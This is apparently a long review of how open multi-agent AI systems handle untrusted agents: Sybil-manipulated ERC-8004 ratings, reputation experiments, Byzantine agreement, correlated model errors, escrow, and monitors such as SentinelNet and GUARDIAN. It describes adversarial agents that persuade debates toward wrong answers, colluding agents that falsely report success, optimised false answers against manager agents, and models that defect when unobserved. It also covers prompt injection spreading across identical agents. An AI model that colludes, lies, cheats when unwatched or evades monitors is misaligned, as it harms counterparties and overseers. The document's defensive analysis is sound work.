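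The clique in the simulation inflated its usage but didn't lie about results. In a real market, the agent that makes a call also reports whether it succeeded, so two colluding agents could falsely report that every call succeeded. The proposal includes random audits of 1–5% of the relationships between agents and penalties for false reports. The Sybil test did not evaluate either measure, so it provides little evidence about collusive false reporting, the attack that matters most in today's registries.

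### Public registries in 2026

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for shared registries of agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can write to for a fee. It launched on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. An identity registry gives each agent a number, and a reputation registry stores ratings from clients. A third registry is meant to store independent checks of agents' work, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) described it as not yet meaningfully populated.

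In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. To find Sybil reviewers, they looked for wallets whose first money came from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
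| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Suspected Sybils among reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing suspects | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of giving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Wallets can share a source of money without being controlled by one party, for example when a platform pays its users' first fees. But Xiong and colleagues also found groups of reviewers that moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

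The registry has few defences against this. An agent's owner can't rate it from their registered wallet but can open another and use that. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent, and between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry also accepts enormous numbers as ratings and returns a simple average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

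Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop that trick, but manipulation would still be cheap. An attacker needs about n(h − m)/(100 − h) perfect ratings to raise the average of n existing ratings from m to a threshold h. An agent with 100 ratings that average 80 needs 100 more perfect ratings to reach 90, which costs about 27 cents on Base. The typical rated agent needed only one perfect rating.

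Even honest ratings are hard to compare because the standard lets reviewers decide what each number means. Some reviewers used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100, while another common label records revenue in dollars. An identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer may get a good reputation without having earned it.

The standard's designers warn that unfiltered ratings invite Sybil attacks. They expect other services to select reliable reviewers, and didn't intend the raw average as a measure of trust. Xiong and colleagues accept this but found that the services needed to judge reviewers did not yet exist. They also didn't establish whether the manipulation had cost anyone money. There was little to steal, because the median agent on Base for which they could trace payments had received only $0.70.

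They recommend fixed scales, a median instead of an average, proof of a transaction, and a limit on the influence of each principal rather than each wallet. Each would make manipulation harder, but none is sufficient alone. A cheat can pay its own agent from a second wallet and present the receipt, and a median fails once invented reviewers supply half the ratings. Requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if they lie would make fake ratings more expensive, but it would also discourage honest customers with little money from rating.

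### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have also tested whether language-model agents cooperate more when they have reputations. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave agents a system called RepuNet and observed them in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary-contribution task and an investment game. After each meeting, an agent described its partner's reputation in words, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay connected. It could also gossip about the partner to other agents.

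Without RepuNet, the agents pursued their own gain until cooperation collapsed, but with it they kept cooperating in all three settings. Agents with good reputations formed close groups and cut off those that exploited others. Removing any part of RepuNet reduced cooperation, sometimes to the point of collapse. Zhu and colleagues object that the experiment included altruistic agents from the start, so it can't show that reputation is enough to make selfish agents cooperate.

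Zhu and colleagues built ALIGN, a system that instructs every agent to pursue its own long-term interest. An agent affected by another's action gossips about it in a public message, using one of five graded tones. The researchers tested eight models in donation and other matrix games, a longer game with changing resources, and a simulated market. In the donation game without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never cooperated, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 8% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 36%. The researchers report that adding gossip consistently increased cooperation and total payoffs.

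Reasoning models responded to incentives most clearly. They refused to cooperate when nobody would find out and cooperated when a good reputation would benefit them, as the theory of reputation as a threat predicts. Chat models often cooperated even when they had nothing to gain. Gossip also helped agents identify and avoid persistent defectors, and agents could detect some lies by comparing messages with their own experience. That check is much less useful to an agent choosing between strangers, because it has no experience with them.

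*CoopEval* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of reputation. Its agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They also did slightly worse when given more detail about a partner's past. Timing may explain part of the first result, because agents without a history appear mainly at the start, before any partner has failed to cooperate. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that models automatically reward a good record. When agents could instead agree on a contract, one well-designed proposal was often enough to establish cooperation.

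*SODE* (2026) proposes separate tests for reputation as a signal and as a threat. The first pairs agents once with strangers whose scores are high, medium or low, and compares how often they cooperate, to see whether they use others' reputations. The second changes whether others can observe the agents, to see whether they protect their own reputations. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, choosing its partners well but cheating whenever it had the chance.

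Ren and colleagues found that their agents preferred to share positive gossip, whereas people tend to prefer negative gossip. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, a 2026 study of reputation in groups, concluded that current models are too forgiving as judges of reputation and unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run. Both tendencies make an honest mistake less likely to ruin an agent, but they also weaken the deterrent to cheating. If only one victim in five reports a fraud, a customer learns fairly little from seeing no complaints.

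### Gains and losses for honest agents

Agents that behave well can profit from the reputation they earn. Studies of eBay have generally found that sellers with better ratings get higher prices. Customers gain too, because they can deal with strangers they would otherwise have refused.

Honest newcomers don't share in these gains at first. Even where nobody treats them worse for being new, they compete with agents that have hundreds of good ratings. AgentRank-UC guarantees every agent a minimum score by including newcomers in v, and in simulation a good newcomer rose through the ranking as it gained experience. But if every new identity gets an equal share of v, Sybils get the same share as honest newcomers. With α = 0.8, 100 honest agents and 900 invented ones, the inventor receives at least 18% of the usage score before any of the invented agents is called. Krishanamachari and Rajesh therefore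 suggest giving new identities little influence at first, and more if they have verified credentials, which again disadvantages honest agents that have no one to issue them credentials.

RepuNet has a different bias against newcomers. Its agents can cut a connection because of gossip, but can't form one with an agent they have never met. An honest agent can therefore lose partners because of criticism, but can't gain new ones through praise.

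Fear of retaliation also makes ratings less informative. A customer who complains about a seller may get a bad rating in return, so many people say nothing. In 2008, eBay therefore stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. On ERC-8004, the reviewer's address is public, and retaliating against a reviewer that is itself a registered agent costs less than a cent on two of the three blockchains. One-way ratings prevent retaliation, but they let a dishonest buyer demand a refund from an honest seller by threatening a bad review.

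The damage from a single error depends on how others use the record. Suppose buyers require an average of at least 90, and an agent with four ratings of 100 receives one of 0. Its average falls to 80, and it needs five more perfect ratings to recover, but it can't earn them because no buyer will hire it. Zhu and colleagues' example of a strategy that sustains cooperation is harsher, because donors help only recipients that have never defected. If honest agents make a mistake in 1% of rounds, only 37% still have a clean record after 100 rounds.

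In groups, one agent's bad reputation can harm everyone. The stable rules in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". If each agent has a 5% chance of having an undeserved bad reputation, 14% of groups of three contain at least one such agent and receive no help.

Letting old ratings fade helps honest agents recover from bad ones. In AgentRank-UC's simulations, a shorter memory made improving agents rise faster and declining ones fall sooner. But fading also lets a patient cheat wait until its past no longer counts. Letting agents challenge undeserved ratings would be a better remedy, but this requires evidence. A receipt can prove that a complainant paid but not whether the seller delivered, and if two agents disagree about delivery, somebody still has to decide which one to believe.

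## Protocols that work although some participants lie

A marketplace can try to work out whether the buyer or the seller is more honest when they disagree about whether a file arrived, or it can arrange the deal so that neither gains from lying. If the buyer already knows the hash of the file it wants, it can pay into a program that releases the money only when the seller posts a file with that hash, so the seller's honesty matters much less.

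These protocols still depend on assumptions, such as that liars are a small minority or that a chip's manufacturer is trustworthy. They also require extra messages, computing time or locked-up money.

### Four record-keepers and one liar

Suppose four agents with different owners jointly keep a marketplace's payment record. A buyer with £100 signs two orders at almost the same time, each paying the whole £100 to a different seller. The four agents have to agree on which order counts, although one agent may be Byzantine and tell each seller something different.

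A protocol achieves Byzantine agreement if every honest agent decides on a value, all honest agents decide on the same value, and they keep the value they started with whenever they all started with the same one. The last condition rules out a protocol that ignores its inputs and always gives the same answer.

Suppose there are four record-keepers, and at most one lies. Each honest one confirms only the first order it receives, and an order counts once three of the four have signed a confirmation. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. Two different orders therefore can't both count, because that honest member would have had to confirm both.

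Three record-keepers would be too few. If two confirmations were enough, the two pairs giving them may share only the liar, which can confirm one order to the first seller and the other order to the second. Requiring all three confirmations would let the liar block every payment by staying silent.

The same reasoning applies to n agents with up to f liars. An agent can't wait for more than n − f replies, since the liars may never answer, and it can't tell a silent liar from an honest agent whose message is late. Two groups of n − f share at least n − 2f members. At least one shared member is sure to be honest only if n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. If messages always arrived by a known deadline, signatures would let a group tolerate more liars, because agents could compare signed statements before deciding.

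Delays can also prevent a decision. If two record-keepers receive one order first and two receive the other, neither order gets three confirmations. Practical protocols add more rounds in which a changing leader proposes one order, but these succeed only once messages arrive reasonably quickly. When delays have no limit, no protocol can guarantee a decision without random choices.

If every agent writes to every other agent, a single round takes n(n − 1) messages, which is 12 for four agents and 9,900 for a hundred. Exact agreement also takes at least f + 1 rounds, as Anand and Pappas note in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026). The formula counts identities, so a party that controls two of the four record-keepers can defeat the protocol. An open system must therefore limit new identities before it can rely on Byzantine agreement.

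### Language models as participants

The proofs assume that honest agents follow the protocol exactly, which language models often fail to do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with its own number but had no reason to prefer it, and all agents saw each other's proposals in each of up to 50 rounds. Even without liars, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with all agents agreeing on one of the starting numbers. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. When the researchers added liars, the groups rarely agreed on a bad number, but they often ran out of rounds before agreeing.

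Warning agents that some participants might be malicious did some of the same damage, although none were. Qwen3-14B's success rate was 75.4% without the warning in its instructions and 59.1% with it.

Anand and Pappas found similar failures in groups with 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, even when there were few enough liars for agreement to be possible in theory. They then added a filter written in ordinary code. If there may be f liars, the filter discards the f lowest and f highest proposals and passes the rest to the model. Suppose honest agents propose 20, 22, 23, 25 and 26, and two liars propose 0 and 50. With f = 2, only 22, 23 and 25 remain. A liar's number can pass the filter only if it falls within the range of the honest proposals, so it can't move the group outside that range.

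In ten trials with four liars, a filter that discarded six numbers from each end raised the success rate from 20% to 100%. With no liars, it raised the rate from 60% to 100%, so the filter also helped honest agents work together. The test was fairly easy because the liars had instructions to push towards the extremes, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler liar could evade the filter by staying within the range of honest agents' numbers. Larger models would probably do better without help than the small ones used in both experiments. Still, a designer can avoid much of the problem by using the models only to produce answers and leaving the counting to ordinary software.

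### Agreement and truth

Agents can follow a protocol perfectly and still agree on something false. This hardly matters for the payment record, where either order will do as long as everyone uses the same one. But on a medical or legal question, the group needs the right answer. A majority vote makes the right answer more likely if the agents are usually right and make their mistakes independently.

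Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If pairs of models have an average error correlation of r, then k models are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent votes. Kohli measured r = 0.391, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar models join, the total can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

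The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, but would have been right on about 94% if their errors had been independent. The best single model scored 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli's questions included many on which people disagree, so "wrong" sometimes only means that the models gave the answer that a minority of people chose. But models' errors also overlap on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

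Using models from different companies helps only somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but also between models that are individually more accurate. Repeated answers from a single model add less than their number suggests. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts with an error correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent votes.

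Shared weaknesses undermine Byzantine agreement too. The protocol can tolerate only one faulty agent out of four, and if all four record-keepers run the same model, a prompt injection that takes over one will probably take over the others.

### Persuasive liars

Agents can also discuss a question before they vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) proposed a method in which several agents answer separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The agents usually converged on the same answer, and the researchers described them as relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of how the models were trained.

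A liar can exploit this tendency. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three agents debated for three rounds and took a majority vote. One of them had instructions to argue for a wrong answer and never give it up. This adversary reduced the group's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%, and adding agents or rounds helped little. Part of such a loss arises because one of the three votes is always wrong. Comparing the first round with the last isolates the effect of persuasion, since the adversary votes in both. From the first round to the last, groups of GPT-3.5 agents lost 20 to 30 percentage points of accuracy. For GPT-4o, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, depending on the subject. All these models are now old, so the figures show that the attack can work but don't measure how well it works today.

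An agent can mislead a debate without meaning to. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three honest agents a false passage about the question. They compared the debate with a vote among three agents that never communicated, one of which had read the same passage. Debate was never significantly more accurate than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points less accurate. When two or all three agents had read the passage, debate often did better than the vote, by up to 24 points. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points under voting, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true. Doubting a text may therefore harm cooperation less than suspecting fellow agents did in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment.

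Debate can also remove the disagreement that might warn of a wrong verdict. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, but accuracy changed by less than one point. Before the debate, at least one model had dissented from about two-thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts. After three rounds, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Asking the models to look again without showing them any other model's verdict produced about 80% of the increase in unanimity, so arguments were not the main cause. These figures cover the 291 of 600 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, and those programs were easier than average.

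A system that uses disagreement as a warning should therefore record the votes, and run any independent tests, before the agents see each other's answers. Skipping the debate can also save computation, and it doesn't always lower accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small model scored 66.7% on a set of hard questions when it reviewed its own answers alone, while copies of it that debated scored 60.7%.

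### Combining answers from untrusted agents

Written answers are harder to combine than votes because two honest agents rarely use the same words. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) tested ways to combine written answers. In the paper's system, a manager agent divides a task into parts, gives each part to a group of ten agents and combines their answers. Two of the ten agents in one group were malicious. The attacker tested false answers on its own imitation of the manager and improved them over 15 rounds.

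Five existing rules failed. Some let the manager summarise all the answers, with or without first removing suspected prompt injections. Others chose the answer with the highest confidence score or had separate models grade the answers. The attack succeeded on up to 100% of tasks, depending on the rule and subject. When the manager summarised the answers, even an attacker that didn't know the rule, the manager's model or the honest answers could spoil 61% of news tasks.

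*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) introduced the grading rule and reported that it tolerated malicious agents. Against a fully informed attacker, the rule produced wrong results on 90–94% of tasks.

Wang and colleagues propose choosing the answer that most resembles the others. Their rule converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the similarity between every pair. With m agents and at most f liars, an answer's score is its total similarity to the m − f − 2 answers closest to it, which was six answers in the experiment. At most one of the six closest to a malicious answer can also be malicious, so to score well it must resemble at least five honest answers. Under this rule the attack succeeded on at most about 2% of tasks, even when the attacker knew the rule. Without an attack, the results were about as good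 as under the other rules.

The rule depends on honest answers clustering around the truth. If most of the honest agents share a misconception, the rule picks it and rejects the correct answer of a lone expert. The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the experimental results. If two of ten agents lie and every honest answer has a similarity to the truth of at least 0.95 (where 1 means the same meaning), the theorem guarantees only that the chosen answer's similarity to the truth is above about 0.49.

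The experiment also did not test attacks aimed at a particular false result that was close to the truth. A malicious agent could copy the usual answer and change one digit of a bank account number, which would barely affect the similarity score. The manager would do better to compare such details exactly.

### Adding up secrets

Agents can sometimes gain from pooling information that they don't trust each other to see. Secure multiparty computation lets them calculate a result from their private inputs without revealing those inputs. Suppose three competing suppliers, agents A, B and C, want to know their average delivery cost. Their costs are 120, 200 and 150. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 1,000.

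Each agent splits its cost into three shares. A picks 457 and 802 at random, then chooses 861 so that the three add up to 2,120, which leaves a remainder of 120. A keeps one share and sends one each to B and C over private channels. B and C do the same with their own costs.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's cost, 120 | 457 | 802 | 861 |
| B's cost, 200 | 333 | 618 | 249 |
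| C's cost, 150 | 905 | 74 | 171 |
| Sum of the column | 695 | 494 | 281 |

Each agent announces the sum of its column. These add up to 1,470, which leaves 470, so the average cost is about 157. B has seen only one share of A's cost, 802, from which it can learn nothing about the other two shares. From the total, B can work out that A's and C's costs add up to 270, but not how they divide. If B and C cooperate, they can subtract their own costs from the total and find A's. No protocol that reveals the total can prevent this.

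This simple version protects privacy only if everyone follows the steps. C could wait until A and B had announced their sums, then announce whatever number gave the total it wanted. Stronger versions attach secret check values to the shares or require zero-knowledge proofs that each agent calculated correctly. But if a majority may cheat, a cheating agent can often learn the result and stop the protocol before the others learn it. No version can verify that C's cost was really 150.

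The three agents exchange 12 messages, six containing shares and six containing sums. A hundred agents would need 19,800. Addition otherwise takes little computation, since each agent only adds up its own shares. Multiplying two secret numbers takes extra messages or preparation, so the method suits totals, auctions and simple statistics much better than running a large language model, which performs billions of multiplications for each word.

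### Trusting a chip instead

The suppliers could also send their costs to one program that announces only the average. They would then need evidence that the program does nothing else, even if its owner is dishonest. Hardware attestation can provide it. A special chip keeps the program's memory encrypted, calculates a hash of the program and signs the hash together with a fresh challenge. Each supplier checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the hash matches a program it has inspected.

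This takes only a few messages and usually slows the program only a little, but the suppliers have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secret keys from such chips, in some cases by connecting equipment to the machine. Physical attacks are especially worrying in an open system, where a malicious agent's owner may also own the machine. Attestation can't show that an inspected program is free of mistakes. It also puts some honest participants at a disadvantage, since an agent on an ordinary laptop may have no suitable chip.

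### Escrow and deposits

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. The holder can be a company or a program on a blockchain. If the holder follows the agreement and can recognise delivery, escrow prevents the seller from taking the money without delivering and the buyer from refusing to pay after delivery.

A deposit that only offenders lose deters a selfish cheat if the deposit multiplied by the chance of proving the offence exceeds the gain from cheating. If cheating brings in £50 and the victim can prove it half the time, the deposit has to be more than £100. But if the judge wrongly takes a £100 deposit from honest sellers in 2% of their deals, they lose an average of £2 per deal, which may be more than they earn on a small one.

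Some arrangements need no judge. In one, the buyer and seller each lock up twice the price in a program that releases nothing until the buyer confirms delivery. A selfish buyer has good reason to confirm, because otherwise it loses its deposit. But a malicious buyer may refuse to confirm, accepting that loss to hurt the seller, or may threaten to refuse unless the seller pays it.

The interest lost on locked money is usually small. At 10% a year, locking up £200 for two weeks costs about 77p. The limit on trade can be more serious, because an agent with £1,000 that has to lock up £200 per deal can have only five deals open at once. An honest agent gets its deposit back, unlike an entry fee, but an agent that can't raise the deposit can't take part.

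### Help that no program can check

These protocols let strangers deal with each other with much less trust. In the first example of the extended Coleman rule, an unprotected agent facing 70% honest partners refused to cooperate because its expected payoff was −0.5. If escrow costs 0.1 and reduces the agent's loss from being cheated from 4 to 0.2 (the wasted time), the expected payoff becomes 0.7 − 0.06 − 0.1 = 0.54. The agent can now deal with a partner that has no reputation, recognised credential or known owner. This especially helps honest newcomers, who otherwise suffer for the misconduct of earlier cheats. Secure computation can let competitors cooperate even if they would never show each other their accounts.

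The argument is convincing for payments, totals, files with a known hash and other results that a program can check, but it rests on proofs and incentives. The experiments described above measured agreement and accuracy, not whether more strangers chose to deal with each other.

Much valuable help is hard to verify. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can test software and its errors surface quickly, but a qualified practitioner must assess legal work, and long-term plans have no correct answer to compare them with. An escrow program can confirm that a legal opinion arrived but not that the advice was sound. Checking a surprising research result may take as much work as producing it.

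Human reviewers can fill part of the gap. If a review costs £200, checking one opinion in ten adds an average of £20 to the cost of each opinion. But if an adviser saves £100 by working carelessly, and reviewers always recognise careless work, its deposit has to exceed £1,000 to deter it, because only a tenth of its opinions are reviewed. Many honest advisers couldn't afford that. Using other agents as reviewers would be cheaper, but they may share the adviser's misconceptions.

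The client can also divide a £300 research project into ten stages and pay £30 for each. Either side can then stop after a bad stage, which limits the loss without a judge. Staged payment works less well for advice whose faults appear only years later, or for a quick answer to a stranger's question, where even a small deposit may be more trouble than the answer is worth. In these cases, the client still has to rely on the adviser's honesty and competence, and on someone noticing when the work is bad.

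## Monitoring, false alarms and exclusion

A careless legal opinion may look sound until a court rejects it, and an agent can leak its clients' plans for months before anyone suspects it. A monitor can look for such conduct before each of the agent's actions takes effect, while the agent is working, or afterwards.

### Records, alarms and blocks

An audit relies on records. If agents sign their messages and keep copies, an investigator can later establish who promised what, and honest agents can work undisturbed in the meantime. An audit comes after the harm, so it mainly supports claims for compensation and makes similar conduct riskier in future.

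Real-time detection scores an agent's conduct while it works and raises an alarm so that somebody can stop the next steps, but the first harmful step may still succeed. Blocking holds each action until a check approves it. Only blocking can prevent a theft that takes a single payment, but it also delays every honest action, and each false positive stops a legitimate deal.

The harm from a false positive depends on how the system responds to it. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector that checks each of an agent's calls for signs of a leak. At a nominal rate of one flag per 20 calls, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. If each flag sends the call to a reviewer, the reviewer reads about 5% of calls, but if a flag shuts the agent down, more than half of the episodes end early. The paper therefore recommends a stricter threshold for halting an agent than for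 reviewing a call.

### Who watches when nobody is in charge

Reid and colleagues point out that in an open environment, many controls are beyond the reach of the organisation that deploys an agent. A company can record and restrict what its own agent does and refuse a stranger's requests, but it can't inspect the stranger's agent or remove it from the internet. A marketplace can expel an agent only from its own site, and a payment provider sees the payments but not the conversations that led to them.

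*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes dedicated watchers that read the messages between agents and can flag, clean or block them, or call in a person. Its main argument is that an ordinary agent sees only its own part of the conversation, so it can't detect collusion between others. But participants in a system without an owner would have to agree on who runs the watchers and trust them with all their messages. An attacker who took over a watcher could silence honest agents.

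SentinelNet (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each agent its own detector and blacklist. An agent that one participant has wrongly blacklisted can still deal with the others, but a malicious agent can also keep dealing with any participant that lacks a good detector.

### When penalties deter

Winoto and Tang (2008), in *A Study of Malicious Agents in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, treat malicious agents as economists treat criminals, using supply-and-demand analysis and deterrence theory. On this approach, an agent offends if it gains by doing so, and the purpose of intervening is to make offences unprofitable. They think people sometimes have to intervene in agent markets, provided this doesn't upset the stability of the agent society. They expect automatic mechanisms, such as reputation and coalitions of agents, to work best in the end.

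The earlier rule for deposits is one case of the basic deterrence condition:

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating.

This version assumes that honest agents never pay the penalty. If they sometimes do, honesty is less attractive, and the chance of detection in the formula becomes the chance of punishing a cheat minus the chance of punishing an honest agent. If a detector catches 95% of cheats and flags 5% of honest agents, a penalty of about £56 deters a £50 fraud and costs an honest agent £2.80 per check on average. If it catches 60% and flags 40%, the penalty has to be £250, which costs an honest agent an average of £100 per check, so few honest agents would stay.

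The condition also fails for an agent whose owner values the harm itself. A saboteur who would pay £5,000 to see a marketplace fail adds that amount to the gain, so if one offence in five is detected, the penalty has to exceed £25,000. The operator doesn't know how much the saboteur would pay and couldn't collect the penalty anyway. A cheat that can return under a new name loses at most what that name costs, however high the official penalty is. When an attacker has hijacked an agent, the penalty falls on the agent's honest owner.

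Monitoring helps against such agents only by stopping them. If each fraud has a 20% chance of exposing the agent, the agent commits five on average, including the one that exposes it. Raising the chance to 50% reduces the average to two, whatever the penalty.

### Why most flagged agents can be honest

Catching more malicious agents usually means flagging more honest ones too. Suppose a market has 10,000 agents, 100 of them malicious, and a detector catches 95% of the malicious agents but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 95 malicious agents and 495 honest ones, so about 84% of the agents it flags are honest.

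The result depends heavily on how common malicious agents are, which is known as the base rate.

| Malicious agents among 10,000 | Malicious agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | 500 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson analysed this problem for systems that detect computer intrusions. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the problem is still a main reason security staff are overwhelmed by alerts. The survey cites one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were connected to real attacks.

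Watching for more kinds of suspicious behaviour can cause more false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) explains that innocent people match more suspicious criteria by chance as a system monitors more attributes. Fifty independent rules that each flag 0.1% of honest agents will together flag almost 5% of them.

A flag still raises the chance that an agent is malicious from 1% to 16%, but that may not justify refusing to deal with the agent. With the earlier gain of 1 and loss of 4, a buyer needs partners who are at least 80% likely to be honest, and the flagged agents are 84% likely to be. Excluding all 590 would avoid losses of 380 but give up gains of 495. Exclusion after a single flag is worthwhile only if the loss is more than about 5.2 times the gain.

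### Second checks, appeals and partial restrictions

A second check of the flagged agents can clear most of the honest ones. If it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, it again flags about 90 of the 95 malicious agents but only about 25 of the 495 honest ones.

People could also review the flags. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that investigate security incidents, puts experienced human analysts at 85–90% for recognising real incidents and 70–80% for dismissing false alarms. The table applies the midpoint of each range to flagged agents, although reviewing them may be easier or harder than reviewing ordinary security alerts. The last row assumes that people review only appeals, and that 60% of the honest agents and all the malicious ones appeal.

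| Procedure after the first flag | Malicious agents excluded | Honest agents excluded | Honest share of those excluded | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate exclusion | 95 | 495 | 84% | 0 |
| Independent automatic check | 90 | 25 | 22% | 0 |
| Human review of every flag | 83 | 124 | 60% | 590 |
| Exclusion, with human review of appeals | 83 | 272 | 77% | 392 |

The figures in the second row depend on the two checks being independent, which is hard to achieve if both use the same records. If the second check repeated the first one's mistake for half of the 495 honest agents, about 260 of them would remain excluded, making up 74% of all excluded agents.

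Reviewing flags only on appeal reduces the number of reviews, but it doesn't help honest agents whose owners lack the time or evidence to object, and those who do appeal lose business while they wait. Owners need to know what caused a flag to contest it, but the same information helps owners of malicious agents avoid the next flag.

Reviewers with too many cases can become as careless as users who have to approve every step. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn that groups of agents make this worse, because one decision can become five approval requests when a task involves five agents. Their list of threats comes largely from AI-assisted brainstorming, so it shows that the problem is plausible but not how common it is. Organisations may also respond to false alarms by adding exceptions to their detection rules. *The Exclusion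 Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist, so a rule may gradually stop covering cases it was meant to catch.

A market can restrict a flagged agent instead of excluding it. Suppose a spending limit reduces the loss from a malicious agent from 4 to 1 and lets an honest agent keep 80% of the gains from its deals. Applying the limit to all 590 flagged agents prevents losses of 285 but also prevents gains of 99, so the market is better off by 186. Excluding the same agents made it worse off by 115.

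The market can then tighten the restriction if more flags follow. If flags were independent, only about one of the 9,900 honest agents would get three in a row, compared with 86 of the 100 malicious ones. In practice, the same agents may keep getting flagged because their normal work looks odd. *Pre-Crime for Agents* found some clustering of this kind, with at least one flag in 59% of episodes rather than the 69% expected if flags were independent. Someone should therefore examine the case before the final exclusion. Until then, a malicious agent can still cause harm up to the spending limit.

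### How detectors for language-model agents work

Some detectors look for agents that don't fit the pattern of a discussion. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) represents a discussion as a graph. Each agent's answer in each round is a point, with arrows to the next-round answers of the agents that read it. The answers are converted into lists of numbers, and a neural network compresses the graph and then reconstructs it. Answers and connections that it reconstructs badly get a high anomaly score, and the system removes the agent with the highest score before the next round. The method needs no labelled examples of attacks.

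Zhou and colleagues tested GUARDIAN mostly on groups of four agents. When an attacker controlled one agent in a group running GPT-4o, GUARDIAN raised accuracy from 70.2% to 81.5% on general-knowledge questions and from 45.2% to 72.1% on mathematics. However, DyLAN, an existing method that picks the most useful agents without looking for attacks, reached 80.1% and 70.3%, so most of the improvement was possible without a detector.

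GUARDIAN's detection rate ranged from 67% to 95%, depending on the questions and the type of fault. The rate measures how often the agent GUARDIAN picked in a round was at fault, with more weight on early rounds. Zhou and colleagues didn't report how many honest agents it removed, and they count honest mistakes as faults. In one of their examples, GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent and then an honest one that had made something up. This helped the group find the right answer, but a market that treated agents this way would exclude participants who only needed correcting.

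SentinelNet scores the quality of each message instead. Feng and Pan trained a small language model on more than 100,000 pairs of good and misleading answers from simulated debates. In each round, every protected agent uses this model to score the others' messages. It then blacklists the agents that sent the k lowest-scoring messages and ignores those agents for the rest of the debate.

In tests with three malicious agents among eight, SentinelNet classified 86–92% of agents correctly. It flagged 8–13% of honest agents and missed 9–14% of malicious ones. These figures don't support the claim in Feng and Pan's abstract that detection is "near-perfect" within two rounds. Against persuasive attackers, the group's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% by the third round. Against the three strongest attacks, it reached 83–88%, compared with 97–98% without an attack. Detection took up to 1.5 seconds per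 round, about 5% of the total time.

SentinelNet's ranking rule always blacklists at least one agent. With k = 1, a group of eight honest agents would lose at least one member, and possibly three, over three rounds. The tests always included malicious agents, so they don't measure how much this would harm an honest group.

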